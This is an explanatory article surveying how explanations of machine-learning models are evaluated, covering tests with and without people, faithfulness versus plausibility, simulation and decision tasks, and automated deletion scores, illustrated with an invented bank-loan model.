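# Measuring explanations of AI models: tests with and without people, for single decisions and for whole models

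## What is being measured when an explanation is evaluated?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A model is a program that turns an input into an output using a formula that a training procedure has fitted to past data. Large models have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers why a given input led to a given output. Researchers therefore build explainers, such as LIME and SHAP, which are methods that take a model and produce an account of it that people can follow. This account is called an explanation. Evaluating an explanation means finding out how good it is, which depends heavily on what it is for.

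In an invented example, a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay, and it refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds 20 per cent. The model's inputs are income, existing debts, time in the current job and missed payments over the past two years. One applicant has debts equal to 45 per cent of her yearly income and has missed one payment. The model estimates her risk at 31 per cent, so the bank refuses her the loan.

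A local explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. A common form is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. If the average estimate is 12 per cent, her debts might add 11 percentage points, the missed payment 9 and a short time in the job 3, while her income takes off 4, for a total of 31 per cent. LIME gets its numbers by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for slightly altered copies of her application. Another form, the counterfactual explanation, names a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that she would have got the loan if her debts had been below 25 per cent of her income.

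A global explanation describes how the model behaves over its whole range of inputs. For the bank, it could be a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate the complex one. The surrogate might be a short decision tree that refuses everyone with debts above 40 per cent of income, refuses anyone else with two or more missed payments, and accepts the rest. The tree is not specifically about the woman the bank refused, but she can see which of its rules applies to her.

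*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), the starting point for most later work on evaluation, distinguishes global from local interpretability. It describes global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern galaxy formation, and local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as a rejected loan application. Doshi-Velez and Kim's hypothesis, which they offered for experiments to test, was that global explanations matter for scientific understanding and for detecting bias, and local ones matter when someone needs a justification.

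Even for a single decision, readers need different things from an explanation. Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, point out that a customer may want only the main reasons why a bank declined a mortgage, while a court case may require every factor. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, add that readers also differ in which errors matter most to them. A loan applicant who acts on a listed feature needs the model's output to change as a result, so a wrongly listed feature is a serious problem for her. A scientist looking for new protein interactions can weed out false leads and would rather do that than miss a true interaction.

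Evaluators also cannot compare an explanation with the truth, because the real inner workings of the model are unknown, as Zhou and colleagues note. For a long time, much of the field did without serious evaluation. *XAI Systems Evaluation* (Lopes and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 62 articles on explainable agents and robots. Of these, 97 per cent stated that explanations serve a user need, but 41 per cent had not tested their explanations with users. The paper also cites a survey of 381 papers on XAI, of which 5 per cent focused explicitly on evaluation.

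### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers largely judged explanations by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed instead three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and in how close the task is to the real one.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For the bank, loan officers would decide on applications with and without the explainer, and the researcher would count how many of the model's errors the officers caught in each condition. Doshi-Velez and Kim's own examples are doctors diagnosing patients and a homework-hint system that researchers judge by how well students do on a later test. The experts may also work on a simpler or partial version of the task, which shortens the experiment and makes it easier to recruit them. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez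 and Kim recommend measuring how much explanations produced by humans help other people with the same task.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task that preserves the essence of the application. The participants can be lay people, so the study can be larger and cheaper, and the experimenter can isolate a factor such as time pressure. The paper lists three designs. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. Forward simulation tests simulatability, which is how well participants can predict the model's output when given an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what change to the input would produce a different one. In the last two designs, answers are judged against what the model does, even when the model is wrong, so a participant gets credit for correctly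 predicting that the bank's model will accept an applicant it should reject.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher computes a proxy, a formal property that stands in for the quantity of interest because it is easier to measure. A typical proxy is the depth of a decision tree, by which the bank's tree with two questions scores better than a tree with twelve. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such evaluations most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the property, but also allowed them for immature methods and where an experiment on people would be unethical.

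*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review (Vilone and Longo, 2020), describes a user study that tested whether a model's size indicates how comprehensible it is. People considered some larger models more comprehensible than smaller ones. The larger models contained more information relevant to the classification, and users were reluctant to accept a simple model of something they believed to be complex. Only tests with people can therefore show whether ranking decision trees by depth also ranks them by comprehensibility.

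Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels of evaluation to inform one another. Real tasks should determine what the simplified experiments keep, and a method's score on a proxy should reflect how it performs in use. They imagined a large matrix with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell recorded how well the method served the task. Statistical techniques could then extract the factors that matter, though they admitted that filling the matrix would be expensive. Their more practical advice was to match the type of evaluation to the claim. A paper that claims its method will help loan officers needs an experiment on their task or a closely related one, whereas a paper about a better way to optimise shallow trees can rely on formal measures.

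### From three levels to two

Later surveys repeat this scheme in different words. Zhou and colleagues describe the two levels that involve people as experiments with end-users and experiments with lay humans, which separates the levels by who takes part. Lopes and colleagues call them "end task" and "simple task". Suppose that loan officers work through a shortened set of made-up applications. Under the original 2017 definitions, this is application-grounded because the officers are domain experts doing a partial version of their own task. A reader who had only the "simple task" label might place it one level lower.

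Many surveys merge the two levels that involve people into one. In 2020, Vilone and Longo divided evaluations into "human-centred" and "objective" ones, and counted application-grounded studies as human-centred because they involve people. Their journal article *Notions of explainability and evaluation approaches for explainable artificial intelligence* followed in 2021. Lopes and colleagues contrast human-centred with computer-centred methods. In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) show that these two pairs correspond to each other and to an earlier pair from Bibal and Frénay, "user-based" and "heuristic-based". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports the same split in several other reviews, including one on healthcare.

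Both the three-level classification and the two-way split are in current use. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still gives the three levels as the common classification. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, presents the two-way split as the general pattern, with the three levels as its origin, and observes that evaluation without people dominates the literature. The two-way split is useful because much of the practical burden, such as recruitment, ethics approval, and small or biased samples, depends on whether a study involves people. But it puts very different studies in the same class, such as a study of professional loan officers at work and an online survey of students.

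Researchers use the term "objective" inconsistently. Vilone and Longo use it to mean without human judgement, but Zhou and colleagues also use it for data collected from participants, such as how long they take, how many correct decisions they make and how strongly their skin conducts electricity. Speith and Langer note that a psychologist would call a comprehension test objective even though people take it. A more consistent way to classify measures is by whether people take part. Human-centred measures require participants, while automated measures can be computed without them.

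This criterion changes how some measures are classified. Vilone and Longo list among their objective evaluations a long trial at a company in which sales forecasts informed by explanations outperformed the initial forecasts. The score was a business figure, but people had to use the explanations to produce it, so the measure is human-centred. The same list includes a metric that compares the parts of an image that a network's filters respond to with regions that human annotators have marked. This metric is automated because, once the images are annotated, it can be computed for new networks without further human input.

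### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Whether people take part is a fact about the procedure. What the procedure measures is a separate matter, and here three properties need separating.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made this distinction standard in work on language models and warned that many papers conflate the two. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps someone with a task, such as catching a wrong refusal, repairing a faulty model or deciding whether to appeal.

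An explanation can be faithful even when the model's reasons are bad. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu, who warns against confusing an accurate description of the model's decision process with a correct argument for solving the task. Suppose another bank's model raises the risk estimate for everyone in certain postcodes. An attribution that ranks the postcode first is faithful, though the applicant may well find it outrageous. An account that mentions only her debts sounds sensible but is false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit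 of plausibility an ethical issue.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that answers questions about a text and shows a heat-map of the words that supposedly mattered. The heat-map highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. In both cases, the highlighting has no connection with the model's reasoning. Users still do better with the heat-map, because highlighted punctuation looks silly and makes them doubt the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A user who cannot tell good answers from bad accepts them all and gets 70 right. With the heat-map, she accepts those 70, answers the other 30 herself and gets half of them right, for a total of 85. The gain of 15 correct answers is not evidence that the explanations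 are faithful.

An explanation can also be faithful to a model without helping the people who use it. The coefficients of a linear regression are a perfectly faithful explanation of it, since they are the model. Vilone and Longo describe an experiment in which participants had to estimate the output of such a model, built on either two or eight features, and correct it where it was inaccurate. Half of them saw the coefficients. Seeing them could make people worse at noticing unusual inputs and correcting bad predictions, apparently because of information overload, according to Lopes and colleagues. In another study that Lopes and colleagues cite, professional translators valued explanations only when these helped them translate or contained something they had not already noticed.

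Trust is a poor substitute for any of the three. Lopes and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiband and colleagues with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information. The results suggested that these could raise users' trust much as real explanations do. An evaluator who measured only trust would therefore have rated the empty explanations highly.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. When people rate explanations, the ratings measure plausibility. Stefanowski reports a recent survey that supports this. The 148 respondents saw photographs of well-known animals, each with up to six highlighted versions that purported to show what an image-recognition network had relied on, and chose up to two favourites.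 An explainer called ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ahead of ACE with 763 and RISE with 643. Respondents also said which parts of each animal they considered important for recognising it, and some of these answers were associated with their choices. ACE's score was most strongly associated with the importance given to the elephant's trunk, and ProtoPNet's with the importance given to the stripes of tigers and zebras. Respondents seem to have preferred explanations that highlighted what they would have looked at themselves, but their choices cannot show whether the network relied on those parts.

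Whether a test involves people does not determine whether it measures plausibility or faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg mention forward simulation as a way of checking whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. Participants in such a test make predictions and do not judge the explanation's quality. One of the automated scores in Vilone and Longo's review counts the word sequences that a machine-written explanation shares with explanations written by humans, so it rewards resemblance to what a person would have said without needing any participants.

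Usefulness is harder to measure automatically. Speith and Langer sorted existing measures by what they target, and found both automated and human-centred measures for the information in an explanation and for the understanding it produces. For the final goals, such as warranted trust or better joint decisions, they found only human-centred measures, though they acknowledged that their sample was small and drawn from one earlier review. Measures of the final goals also seldom reveal why an explanation failed. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, therefore recommends pairing two assessments. The first stress-tests whether the explanation is consistent with the model. The second is a task that shows whether users can reconstruct why the evidence supports the decision, and contest the decision when the evidence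 does not support it.

### What "global" can describe

Papers on evaluation use "global" to describe the scope of an explanation, the scope of a test, and sometimes a local score averaged over many cases. Mixing up these meanings causes much confusion.

The bank's decision tree is a global explanation because it covers every possible applicant, and it remains global even if an auditor checks it only on applicants under 25. The attribution for the woman whom the bank refused is local. If the auditor runs the same explainer on all 10,000 of last year's applicants and checks every result, the test is wide but each explanation is still local. Jacovi and Goldberg are referring to the scope of the test when they complain that researchers keep proving, by counter-example, that some method is not "globally" faithful. These methods mostly explain single decisions, and "globally" refers to all the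 inputs on which they would have to hold up. Since every explanation simplifies, it will always fail on some input, so they propose grading faithfulness by degree and by region of the input space instead.

If the auditor scores each of the 10,000 attributions for faithfulness from 0 to 1, the mean might be 0.72 (an invented figure). This mean measures how faithful the explainer's attributions are for this model and these applicants. A model that relies on debts and one that relies on postcodes could both yield 0.72, so a customer, regulator or manager would learn nothing from the figure about the bank's lending. The auditor could describe the model by summarizing the attributions themselves instead of their scores, for example by averaging the size of each feature's contribution.

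The mean can also hide an explainer's poor performance on some inputs. If explanations score 0.78 for 9,000 applicants and 0.18 for the other 1,000, the mean is still 0.72. Subhash and colleagues use the term "homogeneity" for whether a property such as faithfulness holds equally across inputs, and in particular across subgroups. If the 1,000 applicants belong to one ethnic group, the bank's explanations have a fairness problem, in addition to any in its lending.

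### Four combinations

Measures of explanations fall into four groups, depending on whether they involve people and whether the explanation covers a single decision or a whole model. A measure that applies in one group does not always apply in another. Robustness, for instance, is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Subhash and colleagues point out that it does not apply to explanations of whole models, called global explanations, because these do not vary with the input.

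Tests of global explanations with people are perhaps the least familiar kind. Vilone and Longo describe a study close to the bank's case. Participants received the rules of a credit model as a decision tree, predicted the model's decision on a new application, and answered yes-or-no questions about the model as a whole, such as whether it accepted everyone over 60. The researchers recorded accuracy, time taken and confidence on a five-point scale. The question about people over 60 can expose a misunderstanding of the model's general policy that a narrower test, such as predicting one new case, might miss.

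Among automated tests, a deletion test for a local explanation "removes" a feature by replacing it with a substitute, called the baseline value, and records how the model's output changes. The usual measure for a surrogate is surrogate fidelity, the percentage of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same prediction. Zhou and colleagues list this as the "level of (dis)agreement".

| | Local explanation: why did the model give this applicant a high risk? | Global explanation: how does the model treat applicants in general? |
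|---|---|---|
| **Human-centred measure** | Forward simulation: people see one application with its explanation and predict the model's output. Score: share of correct predictions. | Questions about the whole model: people study its rules and answer, for example, whether it accepts everyone over 60. Score: share of correct answers. |
| **Automated measure** | Deletion test: a program replaces the features with the highest attributions by baseline values. Score: change in the model's output. | Surrogate fidelity: a program runs the decision tree and the model on the same applicants. Score: share of matching outputs. |

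## How are explanations tested with people?

Tests with people differ in how much participants have to do. In a questionnaire, participants only give their opinion of the explanation. In a simulation test, they predict what the model will do, either for an ordinary input or for one that the researcher has altered. In a decision task, they do a job with the model's help, and researchers measure whether they do it better. More demanding studies cost more, so researchers often use a cheaper measure and hope it predicts the result of a more expensive one. Several teams have checked whether it does, with mostly discouraging results.

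### Ratings of satisfaction, clarity and trust

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues defined satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and wrote a questionnaire to measure it, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. After working with the system, users rate how far they agree that the explanation is understandable, satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals, and that it lets them judge when to trust the system. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a version with eight items and five answers, from "completely agree" to "completely disagree".

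The original evidence that the scale works is thin. Thirty-five people at a meeting of XAI researchers judged whether each item was essential, which shows what researchers think satisfaction consists of. People who agreed with one item also tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86, where 1 is the maximum). To test whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.08). The test statistic in the paper, 0.455, does not fit that p-value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details,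 whereas an evaluator usually has to choose between two explanations that both look reasonable.

Hoffman and colleagues mention a trust questionnaire with only two questions: whether the user trusts the machine's outputs and whether the user would follow its advice. A high score can reflect too much trust. For example, if the bank's model misjudges self-employed applicants, a loan officer should not trust it on their applications. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend measuring trust several times during a study, since one absurd error can make a user suspicious of everything the system does afterwards.

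### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability tests score how well participants predict a model's decisions, rather than asking for their opinions. Suppose 30 people look through 16 loan applications and the decisions the bank's model made on them, without explanations. Each person then predicts whether the model will accept or refuse 20 other applications. Together they get 360 of the 600 predictions right, or 60 per cent. They then return to the 16 applications, now with SHAP attributions, and predict the same 20 decisions again. This time they get 408 right, or 68 per cent, a gain of 8 percentage points.

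A careless researcher could get a much larger gain by showing participants the attributions for the 20 test applications. SHAP attributions and the average output add up to the model's estimate, so a participant could add the figures for the woman the bank refused, get 31 per cent and conclude that the model refused her. Participants can do this sum without learning anything about how the model treats debts. If they get 570 of the 600 predictions right, their accuracy is 95 per cent and the apparent gain is 35 points, most of which comes from working out the answer from the explanation.

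Researchers have run such tests in earnest. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point to three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction, and note that a LIME explanation normally includes the model's predicted probability. Their own study combined four controls, which they say nobody had done before:

- Participants predicted the model's output for cases other than the ones whose explanations they had studied.
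- They first made predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which gave a baseline.
- The model was right on half of the test cases and wrong on the other half. Otherwise, someone who ignored the explanations and simply judged which applicants would repay could do well whenever the model was accurate.
- Participants had to answer every question. If they could skip some, an explainer whose rules covered three applications out of 20 might score 100 per cent on those three.

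Even with these controls, part of any gain in Hase and Bansal's study could come from practice, because everyone saw the examples and test cases twice. Researchers could measure the effect of practice by adding a parallel group that sees the examples twice without explanations. If such a group in the invented study improved from 60 to 63 per cent, the explanations would account for only 5 of the 8 points gained.

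Hase and Bansal also ran a counterfactual simulation test, in which they changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's new output. This is easier to do on a large scale than what Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed, which was to ask people to find a change that would alter the output. In the bank's case, a participant would see the woman's application, the refusal and its explanation, and then predict the decision if her debts fell to 30 per cent of her income. The explanation concerns the original application, so it does not directly state the answer. The model's output changed in half of the cases, so participants could not succeed by always answering "no change".

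The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tabular data, such as census records, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output is likely to stay the same; Prototype, which shows a similar known case; Decision Boundary, which edits the input step by step until the output flips; and Composite, which combines all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the 95 per cent margin of error. The columns split the answers in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

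| Explainer | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

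Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explainer had any effect, so both results need replication. The margins are wide, so some of the other explainers may help by 5 or even 10 points.

In one failure that counterfactual simulation caught, the model had classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the condition for the output. The altered review described the film as "teary" instead, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help people predict the new output. Across all types of explanation, 7 of 13 predictions for this altered review were correct.

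Counterfactual simulation is still used. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to language models, comparing feature attributions put into words with the reasons a model gives for its own output.

### Making decisions with the model's help

Someone who can predict a model's outputs may still use it badly. The goal in a decision task is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

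Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. These are the experiments Vilone and Longo describe, in which half of the participants saw the coefficients of a model with two or eight features. The model estimated New York apartment prices, and its two-feature version used the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

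In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, the model predicts $1.2 million, she then estimates $1.1 million, and the apartment sold for $1.3 million. Her simulation error is $200,000, the distance between her guess and the model's prediction. Her final estimate gives a deviation from the model of $100,000 and an error on the price of $200,000.

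People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the most accurate at predicting its output. They followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although copying the model would have made their own estimates more accurate on ordinary apartments. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who had seen the coefficients corrected this error less than people who had not. A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results.

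The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price before they saw the model. A fourth experiment compared people with and without a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual combination of rooms. They also suspect that, in the first two experiments, people who could predict the model's inflated price used it as the starting point for their own estimate. If so, doing well on the simulation test may have contributed to people's worse estimates.

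In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether a simulation task predicts the result of a real one. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI would say that fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. In the other, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation to help. The AI was simulated, and the researchers planned its errors. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

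| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding about the meal** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

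In the simulation task, people's predictions showed no difference between the explanations, though people preferred the one that showed similar meals. In the decision task, they preferred the list of ingredients, even though it made them more likely to accept the AI's errors. A designer who relied on the predictions, or on the ratings from the decision task, would therefore not have found out which explanation better helped people catch errors. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

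Overall accuracy in the decision task was 46 per cent without the AI, 68 per cent with its recommendations alone and 74 per cent with both recommendations and explanations. This is a real benefit, but overall accuracy doesn't show how people handled the AI's errors. A study of reliance therefore has to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

Researchers can record the time taken in any of these tasks, but time means little by itself. A loan officer who decides in 90 seconds instead of 120 may have understood the explanation quickly or may have stopped checking. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and class completion time and accuracy as measures of how well people and AI perform together. Hoffman and colleagues suggest counting how many cases a user needs to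 reach a set standard of performance, which takes both speed and quality into account.

### Why the measures disagree

Rong and colleagues found that explanations had positive effects on people's sense of understanding, but mixed effects on tests of what they understood. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite was one of the two highest-rated explainers for both types of data, yet it did not clearly improve participants' predictions. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings may therefore be weakly linked to accuracy, but not strongly enough to substitute for a test.

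Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, later tested placebic explanations, the empty kind that Eiband and colleagues had used in their experiment on trust. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which fictional Americans should start drawing a state pension to get the most money over their lives. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. A third also read an actionable explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third read a placebic one, for example that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The rest got no explanation. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help.

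The average error in the test was 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its error was not significantly lower than that of the group without explanations (p = 0.07), though Shymanski and colleagues write in their abstract that it outperformed that group too. The actionable group did earn a significantly higher bonus than the group without explanations. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years.

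People were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were actionable or placebic. For two other ratings, satisfaction with the practice session and the perceived power of the explanations, the data showed neither a clear difference nor equivalence. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings on both. Participants saw their error after every answer and filled in the questionnaire at the end, so they may partly have been rating their own performance.

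The researchers wrote the explanations about a pension calculator themselves, so the results aren't evidence about explainers such as LIME or SHAP. But the design is useful for testing those too. Including a group given placebic explanations lets researchers measure how much of an effect comes from simply having an explanation, which they can't do by only comparing against a group given none.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the disagreement between their two tasks to how much effort people are willing to make. A simulation task forces participants to study the explanation because they have nothing else to base their answers on, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a further study, 11 people did the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as participants in the simulation task had. Thinking aloud,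 a common method for finding out how people use explanations, probably made them pay more attention to the explanations than they otherwise would have.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and others in which participants rated their understanding of an AI system lower after a test than before it. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance whether to collect such ratings before or after the test.

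Low ratings still matter. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that people will not use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. Satisfaction ratings can predict whether loan officers will open an explanation, and a decision task can predict whether opening it will help.

### Who takes part, and how many

Small samples make it hard to tell a useless explanation from a useful one. Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of explainer and data type, most with only three or four participants. They would usually have missed a true gain of 5 percentage points, which could matter to a bank with thousands of applicants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people for their first experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, so a finding of no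 difference there carries more weight.

Low agreement between raters has a similar effect. In Hase and Bansal's study, the standard deviation of the ratings ranged from about 1.4 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale. With a hypothetical 20 raters per explainer and a standard deviation of 1.8, the margin of error for the difference between two average ratings is about 1.1 points. The average ratings of most explainers in the study differed by less than that. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of the raters give an explanation 7 and half give it 1, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had found it mediocre. Cronbach's alpha does not detect this because it measures whether each person's answers are consistent with each other, not whether different people agree.

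People sometimes disagree about an explanation because they need different things from it, so disagreement is not always noise. A heat map over a text may suit a developer looking for faults but be hard to understand for a customer who has never seen one. Schuff and colleagues therefore recommend assessing quality within groups of similar users, which means reporting results for each group separately.

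Results from participants who are easy to recruit may not hold for the people an explanation is meant for. Buçinca and colleagues and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited lay people online, which was reasonable for tasks about meals and apartments. But testing lay people cannot show whether a doctor would notice a wrong diagnosis, because they lack the knowledge that lets a doctor overrule the model. Hase and Bansal tested students who, unlike most of the public, had studied statistics or computer science. If these students could not use an explanation, a typical loan applicant would probably struggle with it too, but the applicant may also struggle with explanations the students could use.

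### How rare such tests are

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. Three people read each of the 253, removed 16 as off topic and found a human study in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 are 54 per cent of the 237 and 0.7 per cent of all the papers. The quality of the human studies was uneven. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part, and some studies simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

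The figure of 0.7 per cent is almost certainly too low. The group of 253 included only papers with a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms included neither "study" nor "participant", so the phrase "a user study with 40 participants" would not have qualified a paper. The abstracts by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Buçinca, Shymanski and their colleagues all describe experiments with people, but none contains a matching phrase. The total of 18,254 also includes papers that may not need a test with people, such as those that use explanations to make a scientific discovery that experts can check directly.

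Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7 per cent. Other surveys suggest that the undercount could be larger. Rong and colleagues found their 97 papers in only nine conferences over five years, which is three-quarters of the number Suh and colleagues found in the whole database. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a survey by Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. Papers at leading conferences are probably better tested than most, so the share for the whole field is likely between 0.7 and 20 per cent.

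## How are explanations of single decisions scored without people?

Few papers test explanations with people, so most of the evidence about explainers comes from scores that a program computes. The program has no correct explanation to compare them with, because nobody knows how much the woman's debts, missed payment and income contributed to her estimated risk.

Evaluators therefore assume that a faithful explanation would behave in a certain way, then check whether the explanation does. For instance, they may assume that removing an important feature changes the output, or that similar applicants should get similar explanations. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) groups the scores by their underlying assumptions, any of which can be false.

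### Deleting and inserting features

The deletion score rests on the assumption that a model becomes less confident in its output as it loses the features it relied on. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed a version for image classifiers in the paper that introduced the RISE explainer. The evaluator ranks the pixels of an image by their attributions, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a baseline value such as grey, and records the probability that the model now gives to the class it originally predicted. The evaluator repeats this with the next pixels in the ranking until none of the original image is left. The score is the area under the curve of this probability plotted against the share of pixels removed. A faithful ranking should make the curve drop early, so a smaller area is better.

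The insertion score reverses the procedure. The evaluator starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in order of importance. The probability should rise early, so a larger area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted scores that do not depend on what people would look at. If a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a faithful explanation highlights the road too. An evaluator who compared the explanation with a box people had drawn around the car would count the highlighted road as an error.

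As an invented example, a model outputs 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, and the input to explain is a = b = c = 1, which gives an output of 1. One explainer ranks the features a, b, c, and another ranks them c, b, a. With baseline values of zero, deleting a lowers the output to 0.4, deleting b as well lowers it to 0.1, and deleting c brings it to 0. When these four outputs are plotted against the fraction of features deleted and joined by straight lines, the area under the lines consists of three strips, each one-third wide, with average heights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The total area is (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.33. The same calculation for the order c, b, a gives 0.67. The first explainer gets the better, lower score, as it should, because a has the largest weight.

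If the evaluator instead uses 1 as the baseline value of a and keeps zero for b and c, "deleting" a changes nothing, because a is already 1.

| Baseline value of a | Order of deletion | Output at start | After one deletion | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a, b, c | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | **0.33** |
| 0 | c, b, a | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
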